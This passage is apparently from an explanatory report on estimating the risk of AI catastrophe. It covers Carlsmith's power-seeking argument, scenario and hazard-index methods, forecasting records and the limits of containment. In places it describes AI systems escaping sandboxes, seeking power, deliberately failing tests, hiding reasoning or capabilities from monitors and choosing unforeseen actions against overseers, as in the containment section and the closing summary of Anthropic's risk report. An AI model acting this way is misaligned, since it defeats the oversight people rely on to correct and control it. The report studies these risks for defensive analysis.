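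Step 4 depends not only on attainable power but also on the systems' dispositions and on how people respond to earlier, smaller accidents. Carlsmith gave it only 65% partly because he expected such accidents to serve as warnings, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. So the range from 0.1% to 18% shows how sensitive the answer is to these two judgements, and is not a confidence interval.

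For step 5, Carlsmith discusses what a system would need to succeed in an attempt to gain power. A system might be an excellent hacker by today's standards and still fail against the defences of its own time. It might try to improve itself but lack the chips. Automated factories would help it, because it could control them without human workers. He warns against assuming that a system better than humans can do anything physically possible, but also against ruling out strategies with too much confidence. These considerations are sensible, but they don't support 40% any more clearly than 20% or 70%.

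### Why multiplying stages can understate the risk

Carlsmith discusses several ways a long chain of probabilities can mislead. For example, people may not fully take the earlier steps into account when estimating later ones. Step 5 assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. If they have, they have probably turned out to be good at gaining power, which makes the next step more likely too.

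Suppose an analyst thinks attainable power is equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, steps 4 and 5 each have a probability of 95%. If it is low, their probabilities are 10% and 5%. The averages are 52.5% for step 4 and 50% for step 5. Multiplying these averages by Carlsmith's figures for the other steps gives 5.2%, almost the same as his original result. But the correct total is the average of the results for the high and low cases, 18% and 0.1%, which is 9%.

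The first calculation is wrong because it uses 50% for step 5. Attainable power is high in most of the cases that get past step 4, so the right figure is 86%. Carlsmith defined his probabilities as conditional on the earlier steps, which avoids the error in principle. But nobody, including Carlsmith, can easily check whether he took the earlier steps into account enough.

Something similar may have happened when a group of superforecasters went through the same argument. They gave 25% for step 4, 5% for step 5 and 40% for step 6. These multiply to 0.5%, so the product of all the steps could be no higher, even if the first three were certain. Yet their overall estimate was 1%. A group's figures don't have to multiply exactly, because the people who give a high probability for one step may also give high ones for the others. But a reader who had only the group's figures for the separate steps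 would have calculated a total lower than the group's own estimate.

The number of steps also affects the result, because people are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If an analyst gives every step a 90% probability, the combined probability is 35% for ten steps and 12% for twenty, so splitting the same scenario into more steps would make the catastrophe seem less likely.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith notes that people might build such systems out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in step 2, so his total is a minimum for this kind of catastrophe. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter warned that an analyst can also shrink an estimate by defining the risk narrowly and putting the rest in another category.

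Carlsmith replies that using fewer steps, or just guessing the final probability, has the opposite problem: it can hide how many things would have to happen. He also tried a version with three steps, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. The agreement between the two results is weak support for the estimate, since he was already used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

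Other reviewers prefer to ask instead what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. If ten things had to go right and each had a 90% chance, the probability of success would be about 35%. Forecasters who are reluctant to call anything nearly certain will then overestimate the risk. Neither framing is neutral, so it is worth doing the calculation both ways and finding out why the answers differ.

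### The charge of false precision

The essay in Breakthrough Journal objects to claims about catastrophe that seem precise and empirical but rest on doubtful assumptions. Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental disaster. One of their examples is a 2025 RAND Corporation study of whether AI could cause human extinction. As they describe it, the study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that an AI could secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gases to do so. They ask why an AI that could take over factories to make these gases could not also make more warheads.

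An analyst who assumes that a system could control factories in one scenario but not in another has made different assumptions about its power, and the final probabilities may reflect only those assumptions. Multiplying figures such as 65% and 40% does not reveal this, and a result of 5.1376% would look far more exact than the guesses behind it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough numbers. It compares the AI debate with the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Like people assessing the risks of AI, those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement. When a choice is unavoidable, and doing nothing is one of the options, these estimates are the best information available.

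Carlsmith argues that people who agree that a risk is "significant" may have in mind anything from 1% to 50%, and that stating numbers lets them discover that they disagree. He adds that our actions often amount to bets about the future, even if we never state the odds.

These replies justify giving a number, but only with the assumptions behind it. The Lewis committee approved of the reactor study's method but objected to the confident tone of its summary, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. Carlsmith's estimate is much more informative when stated as "about 5%, but between 0.1% and 18% depending on two judgements about how events would unfold after deployment" than as "about 5%". The longer version also shows people who disagree which judgements they should debate.

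### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very low estimate needs a different correction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, their answer holds only if their argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. If the catastrophe happens, it happens either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, so

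P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

where P(*X*|*A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*. The experts' report contains only P(*X*|*A*).

Suppose a report puts the probability at one in a billion, and we think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. We also need the probability of catastrophe if the argument *is* flawed. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for this too, which gives

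10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Making the report's own estimate even smaller would hardly change the total.

The result depends as much on the second "one in a thousand", the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument, as on the first. If that chance were one in a million, the total would be two in a billion, only double the report's figure. This conditional probability is usually the hardest to estimate, because it applies when the analyst's best account of the danger is wrong.

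Better evidence exists on how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives can depend on them. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. If each part of an argument had a 99% chance of being right, given that the others were, the whole argument would still have about a 3% chance of being flawed.

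*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of a flaw in his reasoning and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each one in a billion, the total would be 10⁻¹⁸. That is still negligible for most purposes, but 10²² times his figure.

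The correction applies to claims that an AI system has some upper limit. Suppose a developer argues that an agent cannot escape its sandbox because the sandbox has no connection to the outside world. If the argument is sound, the probability of escape is zero. If there is a 2% chance that somebody overlooked a connection, and a 10% chance that the agent would find and use it, the probability is 0.2%. A second, independent safeguard would reduce it further. But the arguments for two safeguards are not independent if both assume, for example, that the agent did not deliberately fail its tests.

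The correction makes less difference to Carlsmith's 5%, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of error barely changes an estimate that high. Larger doubts about the six steps could raise or lower it. If we gave a 20% chance that the whole framework was mistaken, and thought the risk in that case was 1%, the total would fall from 5.1% to 4.3%. If the risk in that case were 30%, the total would rise to 10%.

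### The record of expert forecasts

All of Carlsmith's probabilities are judgements, so it matters how well people have judged such things before. In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about whether language models would make human-caused epidemics more likely. The median specialist put the yearly chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

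Most of the specialists surveyed expected no model to meet this condition until after 2030. Testing then showed that OpenAI's o3 had already met it in April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone who had planned safeguards around the specialists' dates would have been at least five years late.

Forecasters made a similar error in a tournament that the institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026, the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

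Some forecasters have instead overestimated the speed of progress. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, included predictions for that year. A later review by the scenario's own team found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, a change expected to take a year would take about eighteen months. This error is much smaller than the biologists', but it shows that adjusting forecasts towards faster progress would not always improve them.

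### From benchmarks to power

Forecasters can learn from benchmark questions, which have definite answers within a few years, but they get almost no such feedback on forecasts of catastrophe. If the yearly risk of a deadly man-made epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, and the specialists could be wrong by a factor of five without anyone finding out.

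The capability can also arrive without the effect people expected from it. The specialists had assumed that a model with o3's score would make an epidemic five times as likely. But in the novice laboratory trial, people using models from about the same time were not clearly more successful than those without them. The specialists were wrong about when a model would reach the score, but that error does not show whether they were right about how much it would increase the risk.

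Forecasting skill on near-term questions also does not settle who is right about the larger ones. When the institute checked the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament, it found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of the risk of human extinction. A good record on benchmarks is a much stronger reason to trust someone's dates for the next benchmark than to trust their view on whether a very capable system could take control of a company or a country.

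Correcting Carlsmith's calculation for the experts' mistakes mainly affects step 1, because their record suggests that capabilities may arrive sooner than people expect. Raising that step from 65% to 100% increases the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. The alternative figures for steps 4 and 5 changed the total by a factor of 180, but no benchmark forecast tests them directly. Forecasters could start building a relevant record by predicting smaller events, such as how much an agent given $1,000 will earn in three months, or whether it will gain access that its operator did not intend it to have.

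## Estimating risk when the list of possible events is incomplete

Estimates of AI risk can be too low because they leave out possible events. Home insurers would make the same mistake if they carefully worked out the chances of fire and burglary but forgot about floods. Carlsmith's calculation follows a single chain of events, and an event tree covers only the branches that someone has drawn. Researchers have proposed several ways to find the missing events. For each method, it matters whether it can find an event that nobody involved has imagined, and whether anyone could check the result.

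Developers already have legal reasons to estimate these risks. The European code of practice calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate large-scale risks and model how they would arise, though it leaves "state of the art" methods undefined. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms, such as AI-assisted development of biological weapons. To comply, a developer needs some list of the events that could cause this much harm.

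### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Terrorism insurers in the United States already estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise for a federal programme, a car bomb explodes at 11 a.m. on a particular street corner in Atlanta, and the wind carries radioactive caesium about 10 km across the city. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for property damage, lost business and injured workers.

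In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing the same repeatedly for advanced AI. They divide events into the observed, the imagined and those that "God alone knows". An event becomes imagined when someone describes it in enough detail to price it, and observed if it happens. They hope to counter what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

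To calculate losses, they borrow a standard model from insurance:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, with *n* = *N*(*t*)

*X*(*t*) is the total loss up to time *t*, *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, regardless of when the last one happened. If the average loss per catastrophe is ξ, the expected loss per year is λξ. The full model also includes slow, continuous losses, but the scenario writers leave them out.

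Each round begins when an agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurance firm, writes one detailed scenario. Underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, use it to estimate λ and ξ. They also update their figures for events that have happened. The agency then adds the expected losses from observed and imagined events. Carpenter and colleagues call the total the "process-knowable risk estimate". The agency publishes it with the scenario and starts again.

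The table shows how this works with invented numbers.

| Event | Group | Frequency | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents disrupt a payment company | Observed | 2 a year | $30 million | $60 million |
| AI agents shut down a regional power grid | Imagined | Once in 200 years | $20 billion | $100 million |
| An event nobody has thought of | Unimagined | Once in 1,000 years | $500 billion | $500 million |

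An analyst who used only the historical record would expect to lose $60 million a year. Including a shutdown of the power grid, which has never happened, raises the estimate to $160 million. The true figure in this example is $660 million, but nothing in the agency's calculation would reveal the missing $500 million.

Even the part of the estimate based on observed events is uncertain. If the rate of two disruptions a year comes from four disruptions in two years, its standard error is √(2/2), or one a year. The estimates for the power grid are not based on any count of past events.

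Carpenter and colleagues compare their estimate with that of an analyst who doesn't write scenarios systematically but has some chance π of thinking of an imagined event anyway. On average, that analyst's error relative to the agency's estimate is

(π − 1)λξ

If the analyst has a 30% chance of thinking of the power grid, the average error is −0.7 × $100 million, an underestimate of $70 million a year. If casual thinking improves over time, π rises and the advantage of organised speculation shrinks.

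This formula measures the error against the agency's estimate rather than the true total, so it supports speculation only if the underwriters' prices are about right. If they thought the grid would fail once in 20 years instead of once in 200, they would put the expected loss from it at $1 billion a year, and the agency's total would be $1.06 billion. The true total for the two known events would still be $160 million, so the analyst who ignored the grid would be much closer. Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios, but this doesn't follow when the bias is in the pricing.

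The main protection against exaggeration is that the people who write the scenarios are not the people who price them. A writer who spends a month working out how agents might shut down a power grid may come to think it likely, while an underwriter who has never met the writer can put the chance near zero. This works only if the underwriters are less alarmed than the writers. If both groups are equally alarmed, the process can push the total above a level at which a regulator would ban a technology, and Carpenter and colleagues show that this is more likely in the early rounds.

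Pricing a detailed scenario is also difficult. The chance of a bomb on a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a stated day is practically zero, so underwriters have to decide how wide a class of events the scenario represents. If each scenario represents only itself, the total will be far too low. If one represents "attacks on power grids" and another "attacks on public services", the agency will count some losses twice. Carpenter and colleagues note that events can be added up only if they do not overlap, but the boundaries between them are a matter of judgement.

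The detail in a scenario also shows where someone could have prevented the loss. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The AI provider could have noticed the terrorist's requests, and the police could have checked the laboratories that held the necessary materials. Underwriters can then price the scenario with and without these measures, which can make it worth writing even if its probability is extremely uncertain.

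### When to stop imagining

Carpenter and colleagues say that the agency should write another scenario whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. But the benefit depends on how much risk the next scenario will reveal, which the agency doesn't know until someone has thought of it. They assume that expectations about what remains to be found are stable, and admit that this assumption could easily fail. If ten scenarios in a row reveal little new risk, the writers may have covered nearly everything, or they may all think alike.

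Comparing scenarios from several teams with different backgrounds would give some evidence of how many are missing. Suppose one team writes 40 scenarios and another, working separately, writes 50, with 20 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all possible scenarios, there are 100 in total. Together the teams have found 70, so they have missed about 30. Biologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. But this method can't account for fish that never enter a net. Likewise, if neither team knows the chemistry on which a scenario depends, neither will write it, and the estimate of 30 will be too low.

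Carpenter and colleagues point out that an AI system working against its overseers might prefer actions that nobody has imagined, because nobody has prepared for them. In the table, the frequency of the unimagined event would then rise as people dealt with the other two. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret from such systems, although this would make it harder for companies and governments to share what they have learned. They also worry that an agency that has worked through hundreds of scenarios may become overconfident and treat the remaining risk as small.

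Underwriters cannot test their prices against reality until a catastrophe happens. The agency could still measure what share of smaller incidents it had foreseen. If 20 incidents with AI agents occurred in a year and the agency had described five of them beforehand, that share would be a quarter. This figure would be useful, but a team can be good at foreseeing payment failures and still miss every route to a catastrophe.

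### Searching an index of hazards

Scenario writers tend to return to familiar stories. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by making assessors work through an index. Its four main headings are the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, its affordances and the parts of the world it could affect. Under each heading, four further levels lead down to individual hazards. The index is part of their adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate risk with fault and event trees.

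An imaginary AI system manages supplies for a hospital. Its capabilities include writing convincing messages, its subject knowledge includes pharmacology, its affordances include permission to place orders, and the people it could affect include patients. For each of these, the assessors ask what would become possible if it reached the highest level plausible for this system while the others stayed fixed. For instance, if the system wrote as persuasively as the best salesperson, it might talk a pharmacist into skipping a check.

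Wisakanto and colleagues call this "bottleneck analysis". They also have assessors consider harm from competence, from incompetence, and from both together. For example, the hospital's system might be excellent at getting low prices but poor at noticing when the cheapest drug is the wrong one.

The assessors then trace the route between the system and the harm in both directions. They start with the system's permission to place orders and ask what could follow, then start with "patients don't get insulin" and ask which features of the system could cause it. In the second search, they might find the system's ability to cancel orders, which nobody had listed as dangerous because it seemed ordinary.

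The assessors give each risk a probability band, such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 per year", instead of an exact probability. They also give it a severity band and note the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the bands into a report card. Bands avoid false precision, but they still add up. Ten separate risks in the example band total between one in 1,000 and one in 100 per year, and that total leaves out any risk that isn't in the workbook.

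Wisakanto and colleagues don't claim that the index is complete. Even with only ten entries under each main heading, choosing one from each would give 10,000 combinations, so assessors can examine only a sample. The researchers prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, and they accept less detail on each hazard to cover more of them.

An index can reveal some kinds of gap much better than others. When Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the chemical elements in a table, the empty spaces let him predict the existence of gallium and germanium. But nothing in the table showed that it lacked a column for the noble gases. The four main headings of the hazard index are so broad that almost any danger would fit under one of them. A system that could work out a factory's production schedule from the noise of its machines would belong under "capabilities", but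 that heading would not make anyone think of it.

They say the method is best at finding risks that people understand but have overlooked, and at extrapolating known risks to more capable systems. For dangers that nobody knows about or understands, they recommend repeating the assessment and leaving an ample margin. Some margin is necessary, but the index doesn't show how large it should be. A developer that had foreseen only a quarter of last year's minor incidents could multiply its estimate of their frequency by four, but there is no such record for catastrophes.

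### Scenario models and networks

Jackson and colleagues compare two more mathematical methods, both developed by members of their group. The scenario-based method starts with a few representative cases, each defined by who attacks, what they attack and how. Analysts use past incidents to estimate the damage without AI. They then ask experts how much a system with given test scores would change each part of the estimate. For cyberattacks, the parts are the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the harm from a successful attack.

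With invented numbers, suppose 100 criminals each attempt two thefts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is

100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million a year

If AI raises the number of criminals to 150, the attempts per criminal to four and the success rate to 10%, the loss rises to $60 million. This is six times the original loss, although no single factor more than doubled. A developer that considered only the change in the success rate would have predicted $20 million.

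The analysts fit a curve to the experts' estimates of each probability, rather than entering single figures like these. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the curves and calculates the loss each time, which gives a range of expected yearly damage. The method's weak point is that the experts have to judge what a score on a set of hacking exercises implies for a criminal attacking a real bank. Earlier evidence from biology suggests such judgements can be badly wrong.

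The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain quantity to the quantities it influences. An analyst gives each quantity a table of probabilities, one for every combination of its influences. New evidence about one part then changes the probabilities elsewhere. For example, an analyst may start with a 10% probability that a system can get past a bank's defences. The system then passes a test that 80% of systems with this ability would pass, and 20% of those without it. The probability rises to

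(0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

and the network recalculates the expected thefts accordingly.

A network can also represent a common cause. For example, a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too, but most current scenario models treat these steps as independent. Including such connections takes a lot of data. A quantity with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities, most of which experts would have to guess. A standard network also can't represent a feedback loop, such as defenders responding to attackers who then change their methods, unless the analyst adds separate quantities for each period.

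Neither method finds events that the analyst has left out. The workshop of 22 experts behind the paper concluded that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can still help a bank choose between two defences, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release, since the missing scenarios might add more risk than the ones in the model.

Jackson and colleagues favour building several models with different assumptions, and argue that we can be more confident when their results agree. Weather forecasters combine models in this way, and because they soon learn whether a forecast was right, they can give more weight to the models that have predicted better. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate such weights. Agreement between models also can't reveal an event that all of them omit. If five teams estimating the risk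 of a bank break-in all overlook the same way in, their estimates may match closely and all be too low.

Analysts can test parts of a risk model even when they can't test the whole. For example, the results of the trial in which novices attempted laboratory work would conflict with a risk model that assumed mid-2025 language models made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

Sensitivity tests take less work. If doubling one uncertain figure barely changes the total, an error in that figure matters little. Jackson and colleagues also want developers to record every assumption and to revise the model when new evidence contradicts one, instead of waiting for an annual review. All of these checks cover only what is already in the model.

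### Asking an AI system to imagine the events

If people can't imagine what a more capable system might do, they could ask an AI system to help. Carpenter and colleagues want both humans and machines to write scenarios, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using language models to suggest hazards and having people choose among them. A model trained on far more chemistry than the team has read might well propose a route that no one on the team would have found.

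Assessors still have to judge whether a proposed route to power would work. If it depends on facts they don't know, they may discard the correct scenario along with a hundred foolish ones, as an 11th-century householder might have dismissed a sketch of an air conditioner. They could hire specialists or test the doubtful step in a laboratory, but only if they could tell which scenarios were worth the expense.

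Some researchers also use language models instead of human experts to estimate probabilities, because experts who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues mention promising results in which the models' risk estimates closely followed those of human experts. This shows that the models can reproduce expert opinion, which may be wrong. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, since the models making the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed. A model that would deliberately fail a test could also leave its best route to power off the list.

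### Working backwards from the outcome

All the methods so far depend on listing events, although Wisakanto and colleagues trace some events backwards. An analyst can instead start with a catastrophe and ask what would have to be true for it to happen. If every route to the catastrophe requires the same condition, blocking that condition will stop even the routes nobody has imagined. The reactor engineers treated melted fuel as such a condition.

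Even without a complete list of the ways an AI could cause human extinction, we can ask what any of them would have to achieve. Extinction suits this approach because it requires so much. A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Any method would have to reach people on remote islands and in submarines, and prevent the survivors from recovering. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by a scientist at RAND, the American research organisation, takes a similar approach and concludes that extinction would not be easy to bring about.

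According to The Sociable, RAND's 2025 study considered nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering as routes to human extinction. The study reportedly found that AI was unlikely at present to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make the decisions. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers considered extinction possible but extremely difficult, and pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

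Showing that each of the three routes is difficult doesn't show that a fourth would be. The general argument about the difficulty of reaching everybody is stronger because it applies to any route, but it also has the narrowest conclusion. Being sure that a system could not kill everyone would give a developer no grounds for thinking that it couldn't kill a million people or take control of a government.

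Sienicki and Sienicki separate extinction from two other outcomes. In irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it, though people may remain alive and even prosperous. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster if people handed over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until no institution could take the decisions back. An analyst who looked only for conditions that every extinction route must meet would miss this possibility.

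Sienicki and Sienicki also set out barriers that would have to fail: making the system pursue the intended goals, testing it, containing it, governing its use, intervening when something goes wrong, and preserving enough to recover. Recovery depends least on foresight. A town with its own food stores and seed bank is better prepared for a power grid failure whether the cause is a cyberattack, a solar storm or something nobody has considered. But barriers can share weaknesses, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions may be responsible for both prevention and recovery. If the agency that monitors AI systems also runs the emergency supplies, one failure could disable both.

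Their framework gives no probability of extinction, so nobody can score it as a forecast. They suggest measuring intermediate quantities, such as the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, which they write as *G*(*t*) = *C*ᴀɪ(*t*) − *C*control(*t*). As they admit, neither term has an agreed unit, so for now the formula is only shorthand for the idea. A widening gap also wouldn't prove that control was inadequate, because the safeguards might have started with a large margin.

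A pre-mortem is a quicker way to work backwards. A team imagines that a project has already failed and writes down why. Convincing explanations for imagined failures are easy to invent, so the team should also predict what people would see before the failure. Suppose the explanation is that a company lost control of its agents because staff stopped reading the agents' requests for permission. The team could predict that by the end of next year staff will approve 90% of requests within five seconds, and the company could check this in its logs. The explanation would look weaker if the figure turned out to be 40%. At 95%, the company would have good reason to fix its approval process, but it would know no more about failures the team had not imagined.

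## Designing containment without a known limit on capability

An engineer designing a dam first chooses a flood the dam must withstand. River records show roughly how large a flood has a 1% chance of coming in any given year, and the engineer sizes the spillway (the channel that carries excess water past the dam) for it. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one larger flood is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. This may be acceptable for a farm reservoir. Above a town, the engineer might plan for a flood with a one-in-10,000 chance each year, which cuts the 50-year chance to about 0.5%. Where a failure would kill many people, engineers often use the "probable maximum flood", an estimate of the largest flood the local weather and terrain could produce.

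The flood that a dam has to withstand is its "design load". Engineers usually add a safety margin. A cable that has to lift 10 tonnes may be made strong enough for 50, in case the steel is poor or the crane driver is careless. But engineers couldn't have chosen 50 tonnes without knowing that the cable had to lift 10.

Barriers against people can have design loads too. In the United States, a safe rated TL-30 has withstood expert testers with a specified set of tools for 30 minutes of working time, so a shopkeeper who buys one can have a guard pass every 20 minutes. The rating doesn't cover tools the testers didn't have.

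A developer building a sandbox for a new AI system needs an estimate of what the system can do. Test scores give only a minimum, and the limits set by physics are far too high to design for. The developer may know that the sandbox held the previous model for 100 million tokens, which is similar to a safe's rating, but that result may not apply to the new model.

### Why no program can check every other program for harm

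A developer could contain an AI without assuming a limit on its capability if some procedure could inspect any program before it ran and block the harmful ones. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no such procedure can exist. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in the 1930s.

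Some programs stop and others run forever. Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stops when it finds one. Nobody knows whether it would stop. The halting problem is to write a program, HALT, that takes any program and any input and correctly determines whether that program would stop on that input.

Suppose someone has written HALT. A programmer can then use it to write CONTRARY, which takes the text of a program and runs HALT to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If HALT outputs yes, CONTRARY runs forever. If HALT outputs no, CONTRARY stops. Now the programmer gives CONTRARY its own text. CONTRARY does the opposite of whatever HALT outputs, so HALT is wrong about at least one program.

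Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result from stopping to harm:

1. Suppose a program called HARM can always tell, in a finite time, whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I without affecting the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
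4. HARM's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. Anyone who had HARM could solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so HARM cannot exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program that a computer can run, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. A checker would have to work for every such program, so the paper concludes that containment is "incomputable".

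### What the proof leaves open

Alfonseca and colleagues define "containment" unusually strictly. Their control procedure must both block any program that would do harm and allow every program that wouldn't. Their proof doesn't rule out a checker that never approves a harmful program. Such a checker can block every program it can't show to be harmless, although it will then block some harmless programs too.

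The proof also concerns a single method for all programs, so it does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. One of the paper's own examples is the "busy beaver", a very simple program that writes the most symbols before stopping of any program its size. No general method can identify every busy beaver. In 2016 nobody knew whether the best known candidate with five states was a busy beaver, because about 40 rivals might still have been running. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of these cases by proving that none of the rivals could beat it.

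Programmers routinely prove properties of restricted programs, a practice called formal verification. Alfonseca and colleagues mention its use in train scheduling, but argue that it can't work for a superintelligence, which would use a general-purpose programming language and take in information about the whole world. This is a fair objection to verifying the AI system itself, but a developer could still verify the small program that controls the system's outgoing connection. If that program lets through only 20 approved commands, a proof of this holds however capable the system is. The proof doesn't cover what the commands lead people to do, or other ways out, such as the tic-tac-toe player's radio.

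Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without proof of safety, and that people are confident for practical purposes that their phones won't start a nuclear war. They doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a system might be able to do rather than on computability theory. The theory rules out a safety guarantee that covers every program, but it gives no estimate of how likely any one system is to cause harm.

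### Barriers that share an assumption

Without a guarantee, developers use several barriers. Suppose a sandbox, a monitor on the agent's actions and a filter on outgoing messages each fail 1% of the time, independently. All three would then fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

The people who estimated those failure rates must have had some level of capability in mind. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the system exceeds it, and that a system above that level gets past everything. The probability that all three barriers fail is then

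0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the original answer. This is the correction for a flawed argument again, with the assumed level of capability as the possible flaw. The table shows what happens if the developer changes the barriers.

| Barriers | Chance that all fail if the system is within the assumed level | Chance that all fail if it exceeds that level | Overall |
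|---|---|---|---|
| Three that share the assumption | 1 in 1 million | Certain | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Four that share the assumption | 1 in 100 million | Certain | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two that share it and one that does not | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 91,000 |

Adding a fourth barrier of the same kind barely reduces the risk. Replacing one of the three with a barrier that has a 1% chance of failing, regardless of what the system can do, makes a containment failure about 90 times less likely. For instance, the developer could leave out the network hardware, in which case the 1% is the chance that somebody plugs in a cable by mistake.

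A system above the assumed level might not get past every barrier. If it had an even chance of getting past each of the three original barriers, the overall probability would be about one in 8,000, still more than 100 times the original one in a million.

Barriers can share other weaknesses. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic uses its own model Claude Opus 4.8 to monitor agents working inside the company and to review changes to the company's code. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of harmful change, both checks may miss it.

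### Anthropic's argument from limited covert capabilities

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rests much of its case on one assumption of this kind. Its misalignment section is about whether a model might use its access inside an organisation to cause serious harm, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. The section covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic used internally.

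The first claim in the argument is that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get round the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Mowshowitz summarises the evidence as showing that the models do badly when tested on reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and hide its ability.

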